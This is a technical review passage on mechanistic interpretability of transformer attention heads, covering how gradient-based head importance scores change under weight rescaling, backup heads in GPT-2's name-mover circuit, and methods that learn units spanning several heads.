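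The mask score can also be computed from the head output, as in *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) and *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026). If $y$ is the head output at a token and $g$ is the gradient with respect to $y$, changing coordinates inside the head doesn't alter the dot product of $y$ and $g$, because the gradient changes in the same way as the weights of a linear probe.

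The absolute value has to come after the sum over coordinates. For $y = (1, 1)$ and $g = (1, -1)$, the coordinate products sum to 0, but their absolute values sum to 2. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives $(1.41, 0)$ and $(0, -1.41)$, and the absolute values of the products then sum to 0.

In a model with value biases, even the mask score depends on where the model stores the constant part of a head's contribution. Subtracting the head's average contribution before computing the score would remove this dependence.

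Some recent methods do use raw weight gradients. *Greedy-Gnorm* (Guo and Sheridan, 2026) multiplies the lengths of a head's query, key and value gradients, removes the head with the smallest product, and repeats. Multiplying a head's query weights by $c$ and dividing its key weights by $c$ doesn't change this product, because the two gradients scale by $1/c$ and $c$. Rescaling values against the output projection does change it, because the product leaves out the output projection's gradient. If we multiply a head's value weights by 10 and divide its output projection weights by 10, its score falls to a tenth, and the method may remove it much earlier. Without such rescaling, the method works well. A BERT classifier with about 20% of its heads left had an accuracy of 90.08%, compared with 96.82% before pruning.

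In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) used weight gradients to look for the parts of GPT-Neo 125M that let it recite passages from its training data. They scored each weight matrix by its largest single gradient, and the value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 stood out. Rescaling the weights could change that result, but not their finding that this head attends mostly to rare words, with a correlation of −0.97 between its attention and how common a word is, because the attention pattern is the same in every equivalent version of the weights. The pattern shows which words the head attends to, but doesn't show that recitation depends on the head. When they copied activations between runs instead of using gradients, other components stood out.

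Raw gradients are appropriate when the question is about training, which starts from the stored weights. In *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked which half of the heads to fine-tune. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so heads with larger gradients should learn faster at first. On mathematics problems, training the top half of the heads in Qwen3-4B raised accuracy from 42.4% to 56.9%, compared with 50.8% for the bottom half and 53.3% for a random half. This is evidence about where the model learns efficiently, but a head that is easy to train may not already carry any mathematical ability.

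### How unbalanced real models are

The experimenter chose the rescalings in the audit, so how much they matter in practice depends on whether real models differ by similar amounts. To measure this, Kim calculated the factor that would make the two matrices in each pair equally large in eight public checkpoints (saved models). The factors ranged from 0.918 to 1.055 for queries and keys, and from 0.837 to 1.077 for values and output projections, so the stored weights are already close to balanced.

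A conservation law explains part of this. Suppose a query weight $q$ and a key weight $k$ are single numbers, and the loss has slope $z$ with respect to their product. Training with very small steps changes $q$ at the rate $-zk$ and $k$ at the rate $-zq$. Both $q^2$ and $k^2$ then change at the rate $-2zqk$, so $q^2 - k^2$ stays constant. If the two weights start with equal magnitudes, their magnitudes remain equal throughout training.

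In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) prove conservation laws of this kind for attention layers and show that ordinary gradient descent approximately obeys them. They found no such law for attention under a simplified version of Adam. When Kim fine-tuned DistilBERT with AdamW, a variant of Adam, the typical and largest imbalances stayed the same to three decimal places. But fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so this result is weak evidence about the much longer pretraining.

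A factor $c$ changes a head's score by at most a factor of $c$ or $1/c$, whichever is larger. The factors in the existing imbalance are no further from 1 than 0.837, so balancing could reverse the order of two heads only if their scores differ by less than a factor of $1/0.837^2 = 1.43$. The mildest rescaling in the experiments uses factors from 0.5 to 2, which can reverse the order of heads whose scores differ by almost a factor of 4.

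Under this mild rescaling, the top three heads in a DistilBERT layer had an average overlap of 0.79. For the other models it was between 0.56 and 0.74. Kim also rescaled the value and output weights of whole models in this way and removed 22 of their 144 heads. The table shows how many of the 22 were the same before and after rescaling, and how far apart the accuracies of the two pruned models were, in percentage points:

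| Model and task | Lowest 22 removed: same heads | Accuracy gap | Highest 22 removed: same heads | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 20 | 0.46 | 12 | 0.57 |
| RoBERTa, matching questions to answers | 19 | 0.40 | 13 | 18.47 |
| RoBERTa, paraphrases | 17 | 17.89 | 11 | 7.35 |
| Image model, photographs | 21 | 0.24 | 15 | 4.35 |

The lists of most important heads changed more than the lists of least important ones. This matters for attribution because a claim that a head carries a concept usually rests on a high score. The accuracy gaps don't reliably show how much the rankings differ. On paraphrases, the strongest rescaling left only 6 of the top 22 heads the same, yet the accuracy gap shrank from 7.35 points to 1.47.

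The mild rescaling uses factors much further from 1 than any in the eight checkpoints. A decision that changes under it therefore might not change under the imbalance found in ordinary checkpoints, contrary to Kim's conclusion. Kim gives more direct evidence in another experiment, which removed 28 heads from RoBERTa in four rounds and recalculated the scores each time. One run used scores from the stored weights and the other used scores from balanced weights, and their final accuracies were 89.22% and 88.24% respectively. Removing the same heads from equivalent models would give the same accuracy, so balancing must have changed at least one choice of head, but the difference amounts to 4 of 408 test examples.

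Software can cause larger changes. Some compression tools rescale pairs of matrices before storing them with fewer bits, and a researcher may then compute gradient scores on the compressed model. Interpretability tools can also change a model's weights as they load it. The older loader in TransformerLens, the library that Stoehr and colleagues used, folds the learned gains of layer normalisation into the neighbouring weights by default, while version 3 keeps the weights as stored. Raw gradients for the same model can therefore depend on the loader.

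### Remedies and their costs

Kim's most direct remedy is to remove each head's contribution and measure how much the model's output scores change. In all 66 audits, the top three heads were the same before and after rescaling. This remedy also requires the most computation, because it needs a separate pass through the data for every head, or 144 passes for BERT-base. As with the mask score, the result depends on where the model stores a constant from the value bias. Kim's rescalings keep this constant in the head, so the audits could not reveal this dependence.

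Balancing takes almost no extra computation. If a head's query matrix has size 2 and its key matrix has size 8, we use $c = 2$ so that both have size 4, and then compute gradients as usual. Every rescaled version of a model has the same balanced version, and so the same ranking. A similar method multiplies the size of each matrix by the size of its gradient, which needs only the usual backward pass. With either method, stretching a whole head by one number doesn't change the ranking, but stretching some of its coordinates more than others can.

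Neither makes the ranking useful. In the ELECTRA example, both rankings give the same 22 heads after balancing. But the stored weights were already nearly balanced, so this set may well be close to the one that ruined the model.

The last remedy measures the gradient with respect to the product of the two matrices. Suppose again that the weights are single numbers, with a query weight of 2, a key weight of 3 and a slope of 5 with respect to their product. The query gradient is $5 \times 3 = 15$ and the key gradient is $5 \times 2 = 10$. If we rescale the weights to 6 and 1, the gradients become 5 and 30. Dividing each gradient by the other weight gives 5 in every case.

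For matrices, let $Z$ be the gradient with respect to the query-key matrix. Let $\Pi_Q$ and $\Pi_K$ be the projections onto the subspaces spanned by the columns of $W_Q^h$ and $W_K^h$. The score is

$$\left\lVert \Pi_Q Z + Z\, \Pi_K - \Pi_Q Z\, \Pi_K \right\rVert$$

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The formula keeps the part of $Z$ that small changes to the two matrices can act on. Any invertible change of coordinates inside the head leaves both subspaces and $Z$ the same, so the score doesn't change either. Kim shows how to calculate it from the ordinary gradients by solving two small systems of equations, of size 64 × 64 in BERT-base, without ever forming the 768 × 768 matrix $Z$.

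This score protects against more changes than balancing does, but it assumes that the loss depends on the two matrices only through their product, which isn't true of queries and keys with rotary position encoding. It can also change when a tool folds normalisation gains into the weights, because folding changes the query-key matrix itself. If we double all the gains in front of one attention layer and halve the weights that read from them, $Z$ becomes four times as large for every head in that layer. The heads keep their order within the layer but move up relative to heads in other layers. Mask scores don't change, because each head still makes the same contribution.

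## Features produced by several heads together

Removing a head and measuring how much worse the model performs avoids the problem with weight gradients, because rescaling the head's weights doesn't change the result. But the test can still mislead when several heads contribute to the same function, as a well-studied group of heads in GPT-2 small shows.

### Name movers and their backups

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They measured success by subtracting the other name's score from the correct name's score. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of sentences.

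The researchers traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some heads detect that John occurs twice, and others use this information to steer later heads' attention away from John. Three "name movers" (heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10) then attend mostly to Mary and copy the name into the output. The name movers copy names in general. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lower the scores of the names they attend to.

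At least three heads write the name "Mary". Wang and colleagues removed all three by replacing their contributions with averages over sentences with other names. The correct name's lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers picked out the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the removal and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, four had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mainly copied John.

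Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout may cause this kind of compensation, but they did not test the idea. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so the network learns not to depend on any one part. Rushing and Nanda's later work suggests that the final normalisation also accounts for some of the compensation.

Suppose a main head adds 3 to the correct name's lead, and a backup head adds nothing while the main head works but adds 2.8 when the main head is removed. Removing the main head alone lowers the lead by 0.2, removing the backup alone changes nothing, and removing both lowers the lead by 3. A researcher who tests heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters much, although the whole lead depends on the pair. A small or zero effect from removing one head is therefore weak evidence that the head has no role.

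A better test removes a head's likely substitutes first. Wang and colleagues did this for each head in their circuit, and removing any of the heads then changed the lead by at least 1% of its original value. The result depends on which substitutes the researcher thinks of, so they also checked whether their list was complete. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the damage, which should be equal if the circuit includes everything relevant. It was roughly equal for random sets of heads and for whole classes such as the name movers. But when they searched for the worst sets, they found some for which the two leads differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original lead. The model can evidently use parts outside the 26 heads.

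### Answers that only the sum contains

Name movers duplicate one another's work, but heads can also divide a task so that no single head produces the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* gives an example with rules called skip-trigrams. If 0 occurred earlier, the model should predict 4 when the current token is 1 and 5 when it is 2. A head that attends to 0 copies information only about 0, so its output alone can't distinguish the two cases.

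Two heads can solve this. The first always attends to the current token and writes the prediction that would be right if 0 had occurred, such as 4 after 1. The second attends to 0 if it is present and writes nothing, so the sum favours 4. If 0 is absent, the second head attends to the current token and writes the opposite of the first head's output, so the two cancel. The first head writes the same vector in both cases, so a probe on its output could not detect whether 0 had occurred. The second head responds to the absence of 0, but when 0 is present it writes nothing that would indicate 4 or 5.

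The researchers had introduced the task as an example of attention-head superposition, where a layer performs more attention tasks than it has heads, so each task is spread over several heads and each head serves several tasks. After finding the two-head solution, they were no longer sure that the term fitted, since each head in that solution has a clear job. Trained models didn't divide the work so neatly, and each head took on some of the rules.

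Greenspan and Wynroe (2023), in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, trained a one-layer model with two heads on a different task. Each input contains two signal tokens, which are numbers from 1 to 4, and the right answer depends on which of the ten possible unordered pairs they form. In the solution they describe, each head attends to only one signal token, the one that ranks higher in that head's fixed order. The order is 2, 3, 4, 1 for head 0 and 1, 4, 3, 2 for head 1.

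Each head then supports every pair that is consistent with what it attends to. If head 0 attends to 3, the other token can't be 2, because the head would have attended to the 2 instead. It therefore supports 3-3, 3-4 and 1-3. The table shows three inputs for which head 0 does exactly the same thing:

| Signal tokens | Pairs head 0 supports | Head 1 attends to | Pairs head 1 supports | Supported by both |
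|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 3-3, 3-4, 1-3 | 3 | 3-3, 2-3 | 3-3 |
| 3 and 4 | 3-3, 3-4, 1-3 | 4 | 4-4, 3-4, 2-4 | 3-4 |
| 1 and 3 | 3-3, 3-4, 1-3 | 1 | 1-1, 1-2, 1-3, 1-4 | 1-3 |

Suppose each head adds 5 to the score of every pair it supports. For the input with 3 and 4, head 0 alone would give the right answer and two wrong answers a probability of 33% each. With both heads, the right answer has a score of 10, four wrong answers have 5 and the other five have 0, so the right answer's probability is 97%. Measuring how much each head adds to the right answer's score would correctly assign half to each, but neither head has identified half of the pair's answer.

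A reader of the post objected that one head could solve the task by attending to both signal tokens at once if it outputs at least four numbers. An author agreed, but noted that models with two heads still divided the work when each head was large enough to do it alone. Two heads that each output a single number could also solve the task. The same author later accepted that a spread-out computation is not necessarily superposition. For attribution, whether it counts as superposition matters less than the finding that training can spread a task over two heads even when one would be enough.

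Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) presents a toy model that is closer to superposition in the strict sense. It has five attention features, each with its own attention pattern $A_i$ and value-output matrix $B_i$, but only two heads to hold them. A learned $2 \times 5$ matrix $M$ mixes the five patterns into two and the five value-output matrices into two. The layer then computes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{2} \left(\sum_i M_{ki} A_i\right) X \left(\sum_j M_{kj} B_j\right) = \sum_{i,j} (M^T M)_{ij}\, A_i X B_j$$

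The terms with $i = j$ are the correct features. The other terms are errors, which take information from the tokens that one feature attends to and write it as another feature would. The errors would all vanish only if the five columns of $M$ were perpendicular to each other, which is impossible in two dimensions. If the columns were spaced evenly around a circle, the errors would have weights of 0.31 and −0.81.

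Trained models arranged the five features in a regular geometric pattern, much as neurons do in similar experiments, but usually only if the value-output matrices were sparse. This makes sense, because with sparse matrices each error disturbs only a few coordinates. However, the experiment supplies the mixed attention patterns directly, and a softmax head usually can't produce a weighted sum of other heads' patterns. The experiment therefore shows how superposition over heads could work, but not that language models use it.

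### Dividing a learned feature among heads

In a language model, nobody knows the true features in advance. One approach is to train a sparse autoencoder on an attention layer's output and ask which heads produce each learned feature. If $e$ is the column of encoder weights for a feature and $b$ its bias, its activation at a token is

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_h Y_h W_O^h e + b\right)$$

When the feature is active, each head's share of the sum is exactly $Y_h W_O^h e$. We can divide this share among the tokens that the head attended to. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kissane and colleagues used this kind of attribution in 2024 and found features that several heads contributed to.

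Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues point out in *Progress on Attention* that the shares can also change from one text to another. Two heads might supply 3 and 1 units of a feature in one text and 0 and 4 in another. The feature is equally active in both, but the average shares of 1.5 and 2.5 match neither text. In such cases, we can say which head carries the feature only for a particular text.

These shares use head contributions, so they don't depend on the coordinates inside the heads. But Jermyn and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the joined value vectors of several heads and measured a head's share of a feature by the length of the feature's direction in that head's coordinates. That length can change if we multiply the head's value weights by a constant and divide its output projection by the same constant, even though the head's contribution stays the same. If the constant is ten,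 training a new autoencoder would also put more emphasis on reconstructing that head, because the same relative error would add a hundred times as much to the squared loss.

One of these value autoencoders covered two layers of an 18-layer model at once. At equal error, it needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders, so the layers seem to represent some of the same things. The researchers chose these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, so other layers may overlap less.

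### Units that can cross heads

Instead of assigning features to existing heads, several recent methods learn new units that need not follow the boundaries between heads. Jermyn and colleagues let each feature combine the original attention patterns in its own proportions. An encoder computes the feature's activation $a_f(x_j)$ at every token. A list of numbers $\lambda_{fh}$, the feature's head loadings, then determines how the activation moves between tokens, and a direction $d_f$ determines what the feature writes. The output at token $i$ is

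$$\sum_f \sum_j \left(\sum_h \lambda_{fh}\, (A_h)_{ij}\right) a_f(x_j)\, d_f$$

The loadings can be negative. Suppose one head gives the current and previous tokens weights of 0.5 each, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With loadings of 1.5 and −1, the feature has weights of 0.65 and −0.15. A single softmax head cannot produce a negative weight, but Jermyn and colleagues found many features that attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one.

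They trained 100,000 such features for a layer. Features that continue repeated text relied mainly on known induction heads, and many of these features had almost the same loadings. To test whether features need several heads, the researchers trained a version in which each feature could use only one. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often connected unrelated tokens. The single-head version is a restricted form of the other, so it should do somewhat worse, but this gap is large. The researchers called the result a moderate reason to believe in attention superposition.

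Head loadings are not always identifiable. If two heads have the same attention pattern, only the sum of their loadings affects the output, so loadings of 1 and 0 give the same output as loadings of 0 and 1.

Low-rank sparse attention, the method of He and colleagues, learns new attention patterns as well. It replaces a layer with thousands of small heads, each of which reads one direction $w_v$ and writes one direction $w_o$. If $A$ is the small head's attention pattern, its activation at token $i$ is

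$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, (x_j w_v)$$

and it writes $z_i w_o$. At each token, only the heads with the largest activations write anything. For Pythia-160M, the method replaced the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000, of which 64 are active per token. Groups of 64 small heads share their query and key weights, so there are only 96 different attention patterns.

The new layer learns to reproduce the original layer's output. In tests of different starting points, it left 11–12% of the variance unexplained. Some of the small heads show known behaviour in a more specialised form. One continues repeated text only when the next word is "you", and two original heads contribute to it almost equally. Others solve parts of arithmetic problems in Llama-3.1-8B. For "36+62=", one small head responds when the first number is between 27 and 43, another when it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and a third when it ends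 in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions, so the number can be identified from the three heads together but not from any one of them.

He and colleagues then measured how much each original head in Pythia-160M contributed to each small head, and counted how many original heads were needed to account for 90% of the contributions. About half of the small heads needed one original head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the rest needed more. Elsewhere, the same paper gives the share spread over several original heads as about 25%, rather than the half implied by this breakdown. By either figure, many of the small heads stay within one original head.

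Another of their results favours the original heads. When they fixed the query and key weights at their original values, so that every small head had to use an original attention pattern, the unexplained variance rose only from 11.2% to 12.4%. Jermyn and colleagues found a large gap, but they compared numbers of active features at the same error, whereas He and colleagues compared errors with the same number of active units. Both results can hold if extra features reduce the error only slowly, because a small difference in error can then correspond to a large difference in the number of features.

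### Decomposing the weights

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix as a sum of units that each read one direction and write one direction. A separate network estimates which units the model needs for each token. Training then removes the other units, fully or partly, in random combinations and in combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible, and the model's predictions should stay the same.

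Requiring this for every combination deals with a problem that also affects tests on heads. Removing two units that cancel each other has no effect, but removing only one changes the output, so the method counts both as necessary.

The researchers applied the method to a four-layer model with six heads per layer and 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 units in use, of which 205 were needed for an average token. The model's loss was 2.71 with its original weights. With only the needed units it was 2.94, about the loss the model had reached after 12% of its training. The removal test also has limits, because predictions stayed fairly close to the original when the search for damaging combinations ran for 20 steps but broke down completely after 320.

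In attention layers, a query unit $c$ reads a direction $v_c$ of the residual stream and writes a vector $u_c^h$ into the queries of every head $h$. A key unit $c'$ does the same for the keys, with $v'_{c'}$ and $u'^{\,h}_{c'}$. With rotary encoding, the attention score between two tokens in head $h$ is then a sum over pairs of units, apart from the usual scaling:

$$\sum_{c,c'} (x_i v_c)\left(u_c^h R_{i-j} (u'^{\,h}_{c'})^T\right)(x_j v'_{c'})$$

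The number in the middle measures how strongly a pair of units affects head $h$ at a given distance. Changing coordinates inside the head doesn't alter this number.

One pair of units in the second layer (layer 1, counting from 0) makes tokens attend to the tokens just before them. Head 1 looks like a typical previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but the pair has the same effect in several other heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query unit, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query unit had no visible effect on this behaviour. The heads appear to read mostly different information from the recent tokens, although the evidence for this is weak. Several heads can therefore share a rule for which tokens to attend to, even if each head moves different information.

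Other units are more concentrated. One query unit responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and one key unit responds to "it". Together they make the verb attend to an earlier "it", mainly in head 3 and slightly in head 5.

Every query and key unit in this layer had weight in more than one head. Bushnaq and colleagues treat this as only weak evidence of shared computation, with good reason. The method doesn't reward units for staying within one head, so we should expect small amounts of weight in other heads. The amounts also depend on how a head's query weights are scaled against its key weights. We can't compare the result directly with that of He and colleagues, because a unit with 95% of its effect in one head would count as belonging to that head in their study but as crossing heads in this one. The removal experiment is much better evidence, because it measures what happens to attention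 in each head.

### Whether the learned units are unique

Training can also produce different sets of units, depending on the number of units, the penalty that keeps most of them inactive and the random seed. Thurstone's rule of simple structure raised the same difficulty, because a preference for zeros can select axes without showing that they are the real ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested how much their units depend on the random start by decomposing the same model twice. They matched each unit in one run with the most similar unit in the other, then averaged the cosine similarities of these pairs. They did the same for transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. Per-layer transcoders write to one layer, and cross-layer transcoders write to several.

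| Units compared between two runs | Average best cosine |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, trained to match each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained to match each layer's output | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the model's predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the model's predictions | 0.35 |
| Weight units, directions they read | 0.52 |
| Weight units, directions they write | 0.48 |
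| Weight units, both directions together | 0.28 |
| Weight units before training, both directions together | 0.01 |

The similarity of two whole weight units is the product of their reading and writing cosines, so a similarity of 0.28 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.53 for each. The units agree far better than chance, but a typical unit from one run has no close match in the other. The transcoders covered only the MLPs, while the weight units also covered the attention layers, so the table doesn't show how stable the attention units are on their own.

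High agreement wouldn't prove that a method had found the real units, since principal components are also unique. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a range of decompositions may be equally good, and they care more about whether a decomposition is faithful to the model than whether it is unique. That is reasonable for predicting what the model will do. But if several decompositions are equally good, a claim that a particular unit carries a concept holds only for one of them.

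The number of available units also matters, because broad features often split into narrower ones when a transcoder's dictionary grows. Of the features in a dictionary of about 4,000, 57.0% had more than one match in a dictionary of about 32,000. When the limit on the number of weight units increased eightfold, only 2.7% of the units in the smaller set had more than one match in the larger set. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a match required a cosine above 0.5, and many weight units may have had no match. A better sign of stability is that the number of weight units in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 however many were available.

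Researchers may be able to compare models without first agreeing on units. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compare two models' internal vectors, allowing for linear changes of coordinates, to test whether the models solve a task in the same way. Earlier studies had found that Pythia models complete the sentences about Mary and John with a different circuit from GPT-2's. The results were consistent with this, with average scores of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. But the method generates variants of each model by altering parts outside its known circuit, so this test still relied on a list of important heads.

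### The case for keeping heads

Original heads have two advantages over learned units. Under the conditions of the theorem on attention layers, the layer's function determines its heads, so they do not depend on a researcher's random seed. Their contributions also add up exactly to the layer's output.

Each head also has its own softmax, which determines how much it attends to each token. Describing features by their head loadings treats the resulting attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a pattern arises. To study this, Jermyn and colleagues have begun to decompose queries and keys one head at a time. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) also studies individual heads.

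Learned units can sometimes recover simple roles that training had spread over several heads. *Gated Attention Blocks* trains a modified attention layer to imitate toy models of skip-trigram rules, with a penalty that favours using few heads. The new layer assigned each rule to a single head. The researchers could check this result because they knew the rules in advance, but nobody can yet do the same for a language model.

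Researchers can also keep the heads and look for smaller parts inside them. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) does this for the heads that identify Mary in GPT-2 small. One of the heads that steer attention away from John contains parts that respond more strongly to the second occurrence of a name. Three of its output parts affect where a name mover attends, while another, which promotes female pronouns, has little effect on this. Assigning a single concept to the head would hide this difference. The study found no part specific to Mary, which fits the earlier evidence that name movers copy whichever name they attend to.
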